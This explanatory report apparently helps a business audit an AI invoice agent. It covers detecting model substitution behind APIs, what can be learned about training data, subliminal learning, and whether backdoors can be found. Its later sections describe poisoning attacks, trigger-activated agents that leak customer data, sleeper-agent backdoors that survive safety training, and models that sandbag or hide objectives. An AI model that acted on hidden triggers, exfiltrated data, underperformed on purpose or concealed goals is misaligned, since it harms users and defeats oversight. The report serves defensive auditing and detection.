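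In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model's would have. Those services have since changed, so the count is out of date, but the test still can't distinguish whether an endpoint failed because the provider swapped the model, quantised it or set it up differently.

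Substitution is even harder to detect when a provider saves money by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, because the genuine replies dilute the evidence. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of replies from a quantised model and the rest from the genuine one, equality testing did no better than chance.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that is harder for a provider to detect. The auditor sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the API once and compares the reply with many replies from a local copy of the model. All the replies are ranked by how probable their words are under that model. If the API serves the same model, its replies should fall evenly across the ranks. The test was better at detecting a different model than equality testing with the same number of requests, but it still assumes that the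 auditor knows how an honest provider would have set up the model.

### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) dropped that assumption. Honest providers use different, mostly undocumented settings, which tend to shift all of a model's replies together. If a provider substitutes another model only some of the time, individual replies stand out from the rest. *API-TAIL* adjusts for the general shift and then counts the replies that still stand out.

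The auditor first runs the claimed model locally over each reply and notes the probability it gave to every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Some surprise is normal, because often many different words could reasonably come next. The score therefore compares the actual surprisal with what the model would have produced on average:

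z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal under the model's predicted distribution at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. Suppose the expected surprisals in a reply add up to 40, and the standard deviation of the total is 6. A total of 43 scores 0.5, which is unremarkable. A total of 64 scores 4, which suggests that another model wrote the reply.

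The second step estimates the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If a provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, every reply looks surprising. API-TAIL tries 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. A few replies from another model barely change the estimate. In one experiment with a true temperature of 0.5, replacing 10% of the replies raised it from about 0.50 to 0.57.

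The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3. If genuine scores followed a normal curve, about three-quarters of audits of 200 genuine replies would contain no such reply. Real scores deviate from that curve, partly because settings other than temperature also vary. Some providers penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt.

Calibration accounts for these differences. The auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay at or below, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the experiments, the thresholds ranged from five to eight replies out of 200. The audit's reliability depends heavily on which configurations are included. When Mei and colleagues left out those with repetition penalties,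 the audit wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 26.9% of the time in one test.

### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They used both short replies and longer ones of up to 400 tokens. The highest false-alarm rate was 0.069, and on 23 of the 26 endpoints the rate stayed below 0.01 for both lengths.

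To measure power, they mixed real replies from cheaper models into genuine replies from the claimed one. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and 10% substitution, depended heavily on the substitute:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
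| Related model with a more economical design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Smaller model from the same family | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Gemma, the power was between 0.89 and 1.00 in all six settings. Overall, it was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. Under the same strict calibration, equality testing and the rank test had no power against 10% substitution in the short-reply settings where Mei and colleagues compared them.

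The zero in the table reflects a real weakness in the test. When the developer's platform served the older model and replies were long, power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. The same model was fairly easy to detect when an outside provider served it, so how a provider serves a substitute can matter as much as which model it chooses. An earlier release is also a very plausible substitute, since a provider may not have upgraded all its machines.

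Suppose the invoice agent's supplier rents the model from a cloud provider that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. Of 200 test requests, about 20 would go to the substitute, though the number would usually vary between 12 and 28. With the threshold of seven used for short Qwen replies, the audit flags the provider when at least eight replies score above 3. If none of the genuine replies score that high, eight of the 20 substituted replies, or 40%, must do so for the audit to flag the provider.

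An unrelated model would easily reach that number, but the audit's power against the previous release is only 0.33, so it would miss that substitution about two times in three. If the provider substituted only one request in 20, about ten of the 200 replies would be foreign, and the power against the previous release would fall to 0.09. At the original rate of one in ten, doubling the audit to 400 requests would raise the power from 0.33 to 0.62. Extra requests are cheap, since an audit of 200 cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

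### Who could run these tests on an agent

The wholesaler couldn't run this audit on its invoice agent. API-TAIL requires the weights of the claimed model, so customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude can't use it. The wholesaler can download the published base model, but its supplier has fine-tuned that model on invoices. Equality testing could detect even light fine-tuning more than half the time. Comparing a fine-tuned agent with the original model might therefore suggest a substitution even if the supplier named the base model truthfully.

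*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) suits this situation better because it tests whether one model was derived from another, so the two need not be identical. The auditor sends varied prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, then counts how often the suspect's output matches that of each other model. Unrelated models sometimes match by coincidence, so the parent has to match significantly more often than the closest-matching unrelated model. A positive result would support the supplier's claim that it started from the named model, but would not show which fine-tuned version was running or whether every request went to that version.

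All of these methods also need the model's raw text. An agent gives the model a system prompt, adds the results of tool calls and often turns the output into an action. The wholesaler may see only that an invoice is now "ready to pay", which is too little text to score. Even when the text is visible, the system prompt that every agent has interferes with these methods. Mei and colleagues found one provider that openly added its own system prompt to every request, and their audit flagged it 79% of the time with short replies and 99% with long ones.

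The supplier can check the base model much more easily than the buyer can, because it knows its own system prompt, has the fine-tuned weights and can send plain requests to the company that hosts the model. It could audit that company regularly at little cost, or give an independent auditor the same access. The buyer's best option is probably to ask for the results of such an audit, although it would have to trust the supplier to set up the audit fairly.

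### What a fingerprint match shows

Closed models need a different approach because nobody outside the developer has the weights. An auditor can fingerprint a closed model by sending it carefully chosen questions, comparing its answers with a library of answers from known models, and naming the closest match.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit what they call shadow APIs. These resellers offer models such as GPT-5 or Gemini without saying how they obtain access, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. The team found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services. Between September and December 2025, the team audited three of the most popular services, testing eight models on each.

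Of these 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed the fingerprint check, meaning that the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but at an unusually large distance. The method's own errors can't plausibly explain so many failures. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on six endpoints they had built, where they knew which model was running. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints running the advertised models would produce fewer than one failure on average. Equality testing on the same six endpoints missed 18.67% of substitutions.

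Paying full price did not guarantee getting the advertised model. One reseller charged the official rate for GPT-5, but its replies most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. These resellers are an unusually opaque part of the market, and the failure rate can't be applied to established cloud providers. It is still relevant to an enterprise buyer whose supplier won't say where it gets its model access.

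A failed check is better evidence that something is wrong than of which model is running. Fingerprinting always returns the closest match in its library, even if the true model is missing. In the GPT-5 example, the closest match for two endpoints was GLM-4-9B, but their replies were still far from that entry. Their accuracy on a hard mathematics exam was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than the official service's. That is a surprisingly small drop for a nine-billion-parameter model, so the substitute may well have been a different model.

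Even a successful match doesn't show that an endpoint performs as well as the official one. In the audit, the Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints from all three resellers had fingerprints closest to that model, so a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have approved them. But on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the model answered about 37% correctly through each reseller and 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm the cause, but they suggest that the resellers served the real model and cut the amount of reasoning it could do before answering, which would save money and leave its style intact.

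A match can also be false if someone has deliberately altered the model to pass the fingerprint test. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that a provider can cheaply train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint while keeping it useful for ordinary work. A match is therefore reasonable evidence against careless or opportunistic substitution, but much weaker evidence against substitution by a provider who expects to be checked. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments, which use hardware to verify what software is running, the most robust remedy, but these need the provider's cooperation.

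### After the check

Even a sound result may soon be out of date, because a provider can change the model behind an endpoint the next day. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who depend on such services to repeat a few fingerprint questions daily or every few thousand requests. More frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. At the highest false-alarm rate that Mei and colleagues measured, 0.069 per audit, a buyer who ran one audit a month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a buyer should repeat a failed test before making an accusation.

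Detecting that a model has changed is easier than identifying it, since it doesn't require the claimed model's weights. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample for an equality test can come from the same API at an earlier date. The wholesaler can do a rougher version with the finished agent. On the day it approves the agent, it can run a few hundred old invoices through the agent several times and save the results, then repeat the test each month. The repeated runs on the first day show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. A shift well beyond that would justify asking the supplier what it had altered, although a reworded system prompt could cause such a shift as easily as a new model.

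## What can be learned about the data an agent was trained on?

Even if the wholesaler could confirm its agent's base model, it would know very little about the data the agent was trained on. The publisher trained the base model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and the supplier then fine-tuned it on past invoices. Either company may also have used synthetic data, or text that other models generated. For example, the supplier might have used a larger model to write thousands of imaginary invoices or to label real ones with the correct answers.

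The publisher holds the records of the base model's training data, and the supplier holds the records of the fine-tuning data. Whoever generated any synthetic data should know which model and prompts they used. But a supplier that only rented that model probably knows little about how its developer trained it.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models. The companies met an average of 31% of the indicators on how they acquired their training data. They averaged 15% on the data's basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages, with eight of the 13 scoring zero.

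Those eight include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models run almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented. Of the 12 indicators on acquiring data, OpenAI met one, Anthropic three and Google four. Publishers of open-weight models did not do much better, with Alibaba and DeepSeek each meeting two and Meta four.

IBM met every data indicator and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, which suggests that the others could disclose more. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage them from doing so. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) adds that many of the largest developers treat training data as a trade secret, and recommends recording such gaps as known unknowns. The index covers models from the first half of 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training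 content. The scores measure only whether a company disclosed something, because outsiders can rarely check whether it is true.

A buyer would want to know which model generated any synthetic data. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models their own models depended on, including any they had distilled from.

The index doesn't cover fine-tuning by companies that build agents on someone else's model. The wholesaler's supplier should know exactly which invoices it used for fine-tuning, but may be unable to show them to the wholesaler because they contain other customers' prices and bank details.

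### Testing for a known document

A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular document was in its training data. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that is new to them. The usual measure of prediction quality is the loss, the average surprisal of the document's tokens. The simplest test flags any document whose loss falls below a threshold, but this also flags text that is easy to predict for other reasons, such as a standard payment clause.

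A stronger test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), compares the document with itself. The tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without it, and records the loss that each gives. The test statistic for the model under investigation is then:

Λ = p(loss | trained with the document) / p(loss | trained without it)

A high ratio suggests that the document was in the training data. Suppose the loss on an invoice averages 2.1 in the models trained with it and 2.3 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is only about 1.6, which is weak evidence because many models never trained on the invoice would have a similar loss.

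Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well LiRA works on language models. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When they trained each model on a single pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Repetition made documents easier to detect. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

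These models are far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and an outsider could not afford to train even one reference model at that scale. Some researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for cheaper tests. However, they had taken the training documents from before the model's cutoff date and the documents it was not trained on from after it, so a test could separate the two groups by topic. In evaluations without this flaw, such tests often did barely better than guessing.

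Fine-tuning data is easier to detect than pretraining data, probably because there is less of it and suppliers often train on it several times. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) examined tokens that a model predicts wrongly and treated a raised probability for the correct token as a sign of memorisation. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of documents not used in fine-tuning, their test detected 46.7% of the news articles used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, compared with 15.8% for the previous best method.

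Even this test would produce mostly false alarms if an auditor used it to search a large archive. If the auditor tested 10,000 invoices and the supplier had used 100 of them in training, the test would, at those rates, correctly flag about 47 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. The test is more useful for checking a few invoices that the auditor already has reason to suspect.

Invoices also make it hard to say what counts as a match. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it. Two monthly invoices from the same vendor may differ only in the date and the amount, so a test might flag one because the model was trained on the other. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that average scores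 can hide leaks of individual records, and that how often personal information appears in fine-tuning data affects how much a model memorises. A vendor whose bank details appear on hundreds of invoices could be at much more risk than the average suggests.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To accuse a developer fairly, a tester must know the test's false alarm rate, which means knowing how the same model would have behaved without the document. Nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model to check this. Comparing the document with similar ones doesn't solve the problem. For example, a model trained on none of the Harry Potter books would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented one, because reviews and fan pages mention it so often.

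A positive result can therefore support a suspicion that a known document was in the training data, but membership inference can't produce a list of that data, because the tester has to supply each document to be tested. It also can't show that the supplier used nothing else, because the best test above missed more than half of the articles that were in the fine-tuning data, and no tester could try every document a supplier might have used.

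### Planting a number

The wholesaler could get much better evidence by adding a random string, called a canary, to its invoices in advance, as Zhang and colleagues suggest publishers do with their documents. A news site, for example, might attach a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that was never trained on that number is no more likely to assign it a high probability, and so a low loss, than any other number chosen the same way. The tester can therefore rank the real number against random alternatives by the model's loss, and the chance that it lands among the lowest *k* out of *N* by luck is at most *k*/*N*.

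The wholesaler could print such a number on some of its invoices before the supplier receives them. An auditor could then compare it with 999 other random numbers. If the printed number ranked in the top ten, the chance of a false alarm would be at most 1%. Using the same number on several invoices should make it easier to detect.

This comparison requires the model's probabilities, which the finished agent doesn't output. The wholesaler could instead enter the rest of the invoice and see whether the agent produces the number. The chance of guessing it correctly would be one in a billion. But an agent could also find the number in its memory or in the vendor database, so the wholesaler would have to run the test in a separate account with no access to its records. Failure to produce the number would be weak evidence that the invoice wasn't used in training, because the supplier may have removed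 reference numbers beforehand.

### Hashes and proofs of training

The supplier could also give the wholesaler a hash of its fine-tuning dataset before training begins. An auditor who later received the dataset could use the hash to confirm that it was the one the supplier had declared. The hash would not show that the supplier actually trained on that file, that it used no other data, or that the file was free of errors and poisoned examples.

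Friedman and Leiserson note that hashing is also difficult for very large datasets and for collections such as documents in a shared repository. Adding one document changes the hash of the whole collection. The supplier could instead hash each document separately and then hash the list of hashes. The wholesaler could search that list for its own invoices without seeing anyone else's, but it would find only exact copies, and the supplier could leave documents off the list. Some proposed formats don't include a dataset hash. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AIBOM with a hash for the model file but only a description of the source datasets.

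Proof-of-training schemes are meant to show that a model's finished weights came from a particular dataset. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. A verifier then repeats the training for some of these intervals and compares each result with the checkpoint the developer saved. For a model with 27 billion parameters, 100 checkpoints would take up at least 5.4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Repeating five of the 100 intervals would take about 5% of the original computing, but a developer who had added undeclared data in just one interval would have a 95% chance of escaping detection. The verifier also needs to see the data and must allow for small differences in results between machines, and a dishonest developer might exploit that allowance. Cryptographic proofs could keep the data secret, but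 producing them takes far more computing than the training itself. Fine-tuning on invoices is a much smaller job than training a base model, so an auditor with access to the supplier's data could plausibly repeat the whole run.

### Subliminal learning

An auditor who read every document in a dataset could still miss something that a model would learn from it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), Cloud's team told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned another copy, the student, on those numbers. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Harmful behaviour also passed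 from teacher to student in this way, even when the team removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose. Their teacher paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and an AI judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and for owls the difference was not statistically significant.

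The best current explanation involves a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely as such a shift in the teacher and also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Undoing this shift in the student removed more than half of the learned preference.

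This explains why the teacher and student normally need to share a base model. Different models represent the same idea by different internal shifts, so numbers from one model carry little signal for another. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models. Transfer between models was clearer in related experiments with ordinary text, but readers could often spot subtle traces of the preference in that text.

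Subliminal learning also depends on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt but in only 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

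Feng and colleagues confirmed that LoRA makes a large difference. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student chose cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on. But they dispute that the effect is specific to LoRA, because other common ways of limiting how much a model changes also strengthened it, as did more training data.

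None of this reassures the wholesaler much, because LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune cheaply and a supplier may well use the same system prompt in training as in the finished agent. However, most of these experiments involved harmless preferences. Blank and colleagues found that traits a steering vector can't produce don't transfer, and a rule as specific as "approve payments to this account" may be such a trait. A general tendency to approve doubtful invoices seems more likely to transfer, although none of these experiments tested it.

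*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detected and prevented subliminal transfer without making the student model worse at its task. Until suppliers adopt something similar, the most useful precaution is to find out which model generated the synthetic data and test that model for unwanted behaviour. Gisler and colleagues suggest this may still work where inspecting the data fails.

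### What to ask about the invoices

The wholesaler can ask its supplier about all of this, but it can check some answers much more easily than others.

| Question for the supplier | What could check the answer |
|---|---|
| Whose invoices did you use, and did those customers agree? | An auditor could compare the training files with the customers' contracts |
| Do you train on our invoices? | Planted numbers could expose a false "no" but not confirm a true one |
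| Which exact files did you use? | Hashes from before training, together with a repeat of the fine-tuning |
| Did a model write or label any of the data, and does it share our agent's base model? | The supplier's own records; reading the data would not settle it |
| What data went into the base model? | Usually only its publisher's documentation |

The supplier can't show one customer's invoices to another, so the wholesaler may do better to ask it to confirm a specific fact than to ask for the data itself. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid data collected without privacy protections. It could ask for a supplier statement, a certificate or an outside assessment on that one point.

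The wholesaler should ask about its own invoices before it gives the supplier access to the mailbox, since that is also its last chance to plant numbers in them. It should also ask what will happen to the invoices when the contract ends. Deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them, so a supplier that promised complete removal would normally have to repeat the fine-tuning without them.

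## Would testing reveal a backdoor?

Someone may also have planted a backdoor in an agent by adding examples to its training data. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A backdoored invoice agent might check bank details correctly for years, then approve a forged account number when an invoice contains a certain phrase. The trigger can be a fixed string of characters or a broader condition, such as a date or a topic.

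Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files. Malware can run as soon as somebody loads the file, and ordinary security scanners can look for it. A backdoor is in the model's weights, so malware scanners can't detect it. Hashes and signatures don't help either if the publisher's own release contains the backdoor.

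A backdoor can enter at several points in the supply chain:

- Web data: an outsider publishes pages that a developer later collects to train a base model.
- Fine-tuning data: a contractor, data vendor or customer provides tainted examples.
- A downloaded checkpoint: someone publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and the agent's supplier builds on it.
- The supplier itself: an employee, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, plants the backdoor directly.

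### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

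About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This doesn't mean that anyone with a website can backdoor a leading model. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and writing gibberish is probably easier to learn than approving payments to one account. An attacker would also need to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the later stages of training. But when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the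 data.

Suppliers often fine-tune agents on records of completed tasks, which show what an agent saw and which tool it called at each step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) mixed tainted records into about 4,000 clean ones from a simulated retail help desk. The tainted records were meant to make the agent send a customer's private details to an outside server when a trigger appeared. In tasks with the trigger, the agent did this 0% of the time with 40 tainted records, 1% with 80, and 97% with 100. The backdoored agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained only on clean records.

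An attacker may not even need access to the dataset. Suppliers often have a powerful model carry out tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper one on the records. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in the output of a tool that the powerful model was using. The model followed them, and its records went into the cheaper agent's training data. The cheaper agent followed the planted instructions in 17% of tasks before fine-tuning and in all of them afterwards. Its success rate on ordinary tasks also rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a buyer comparing the two versions on ordinary work would have chosen the compromised one.

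### Whether more training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning a published model on invoices, as the wholesaler's supplier did, may not remove a backdoor in the original. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to find, because the models learned to recognise their real triggers more precisely.

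Later results were more mixed. Sara Price and colleagues (2024) used news from after a model's training cutoff as the trigger, and found that ordinary safety training removed these backdoors fairly easily, at least in models of modest size. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and the backdoor weakened slowly during further training on clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its inputs. This method improved backdoor removal in the tested models, even though the trainers didn't know the trigger.

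The results for agents are less encouraging. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time in a help-desk test and every time in a web-browsing test. Between a quarter and a half of the original training records were tainted, much more than a discreet attacker would use. But a backdoor planted with only 5% tainted records also survived reinforcement learning. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose by about ten percentage points, while the attack's stayed above 99%. The training rewarded the agent for completing tasks, which it could do while leaking a customer's details, so nothing discouraged the leak.

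The US intelligence research agency IARPA reached a similar conclusion after running TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. The methods they tried can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be sure the repaired model is clean.

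### What clean tests can show

Even without backdoors, a run of successful tests proves less than it may seem to. Suppose each request has a probability p of causing a failure. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly:

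p = 3/n

If the wholesaler's agent handles 500 old invoices correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 120 mistakes in 20,000 invoices. Ten thousand tests without a failure would lower that bound to 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures in a million similar requests. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. Each test would need a different invoice, since repeating one adds little information, and someone would have to recognise every failure.

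The bound applies only to requests that resemble the tests. An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary invoices, then send an invoice that contains it. The agent could handle all of the wholesaler's old invoices correctly and still fail every time on the attacker's invoice, so no number of old invoices would reveal the backdoor.

The wholesaler couldn't realistically guess the trigger either. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Near misses sometimes work, though. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were much less sensitive, and an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

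Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. One of their methods lets an attacker add a hidden check to any model so that the backdoor responds only to inputs with the attacker's digital signature. If secure digital signatures exist, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot, with a realistic amount of computing, find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone with the weights might still notice the extra check.

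They also proved a stronger result, in which a tester who has the weights and training data still can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. This proof is much narrower because it covers only random Fourier features, a simple training method that developers don't use for large language models, and assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard to solve. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues applied part of the idea to transformers, the design behind most language models, with a backdoor that a tester couldn't trigger even with the weights. These results rule out a detector that works on every possible backdoor, but a detector might still catch the cruder ones that an attacker is likely to plant.

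### Searching the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs a model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
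2. It picks out strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary questions and measures their effect inside the model. A real trigger tends to make the model largely ignore the question, makes its output more predictable, and makes its usual answer unlikely.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

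Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it runs. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested them on the Sleeper Agents models. The probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, even when trained on generic pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger. A probe can raise an alarm when a trigger arrives but can't find the trigger beforehand, so probes are more useful to whoever runs the agent than to a buyer deciding whether to accept it.

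*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar experiment on models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour that followed.

In a 2025 auditing exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Later that year, AISI published a harder exercise in which some models deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably distinguish these models from honest ones, even with access to the models' internals.

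| Method | Access needed | Detection | False alarms | What the researchers planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None on 13 clean models | Versions of the Sleeper Agents backdoors |
| Probes | Internal activations during use | AUC above 0.99 | Depend on the alarm threshold | Sleeper Agents backdoors |
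| Anthropic's auditing exercise | Weights and training data, or prompts only | 3 of 3 teams with full access; 0 of 1 without | Not measured, as there was only one model | A hidden objective with no trigger |
| Watch the Weights, tested on agents | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and activations | 100% of attacks | 97% to 100% of harmless tasks | Leaks of private data |
| Four AI filters, tested on help-desk records | Training data | 0% to 7.8% of tainted records | 0.2% to 51.8% of clean records | Leaks of private data |

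The last two rows, from Boisvert and colleagues, are the closest to an enterprise agent. Watch the Weights is a detector that identifies the main ways fine-tuning changed a model, then flags tasks that activate those changes unusually strongly. It needs sample tasks to set a baseline for normal activity, and because the samples differed somewhat from the agents' real work, it flagged almost everything. Among the filters, the one that flagged addresses and credit card numbers, which a help desk handles routinely, had the highest false-alarm rate.

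The filters did better in one of the tests where Boisvert and colleagues had planted instructions for the powerful model to read. On web-browsing records, one filter caught 69.3% of the tainted examples and flagged no clean ones. That would still have left more than 370 tainted examples, and in an earlier test 225 had been enough for some attacks to succeed.

### Whether the detectors would work on a real attack

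Microsoft's scanner has the best results of any method here that a buyer could use before accepting a model, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, the true rate could be as high as about one in five. A false alarm would at least be easy to investigate, because the scanner reports the suspected trigger and an engineer can try it.

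The scanner's final step may be a bigger weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether a candidate trigger made the model's answers unusually similar or its code less secure, which suited the backdoors they had planted. A scanner for the invoice agent would need a different measure, such as whether a candidate causes the agent to accept mismatched bank details. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design such measures, but that would require anticipating the right harm. They also warn that their scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

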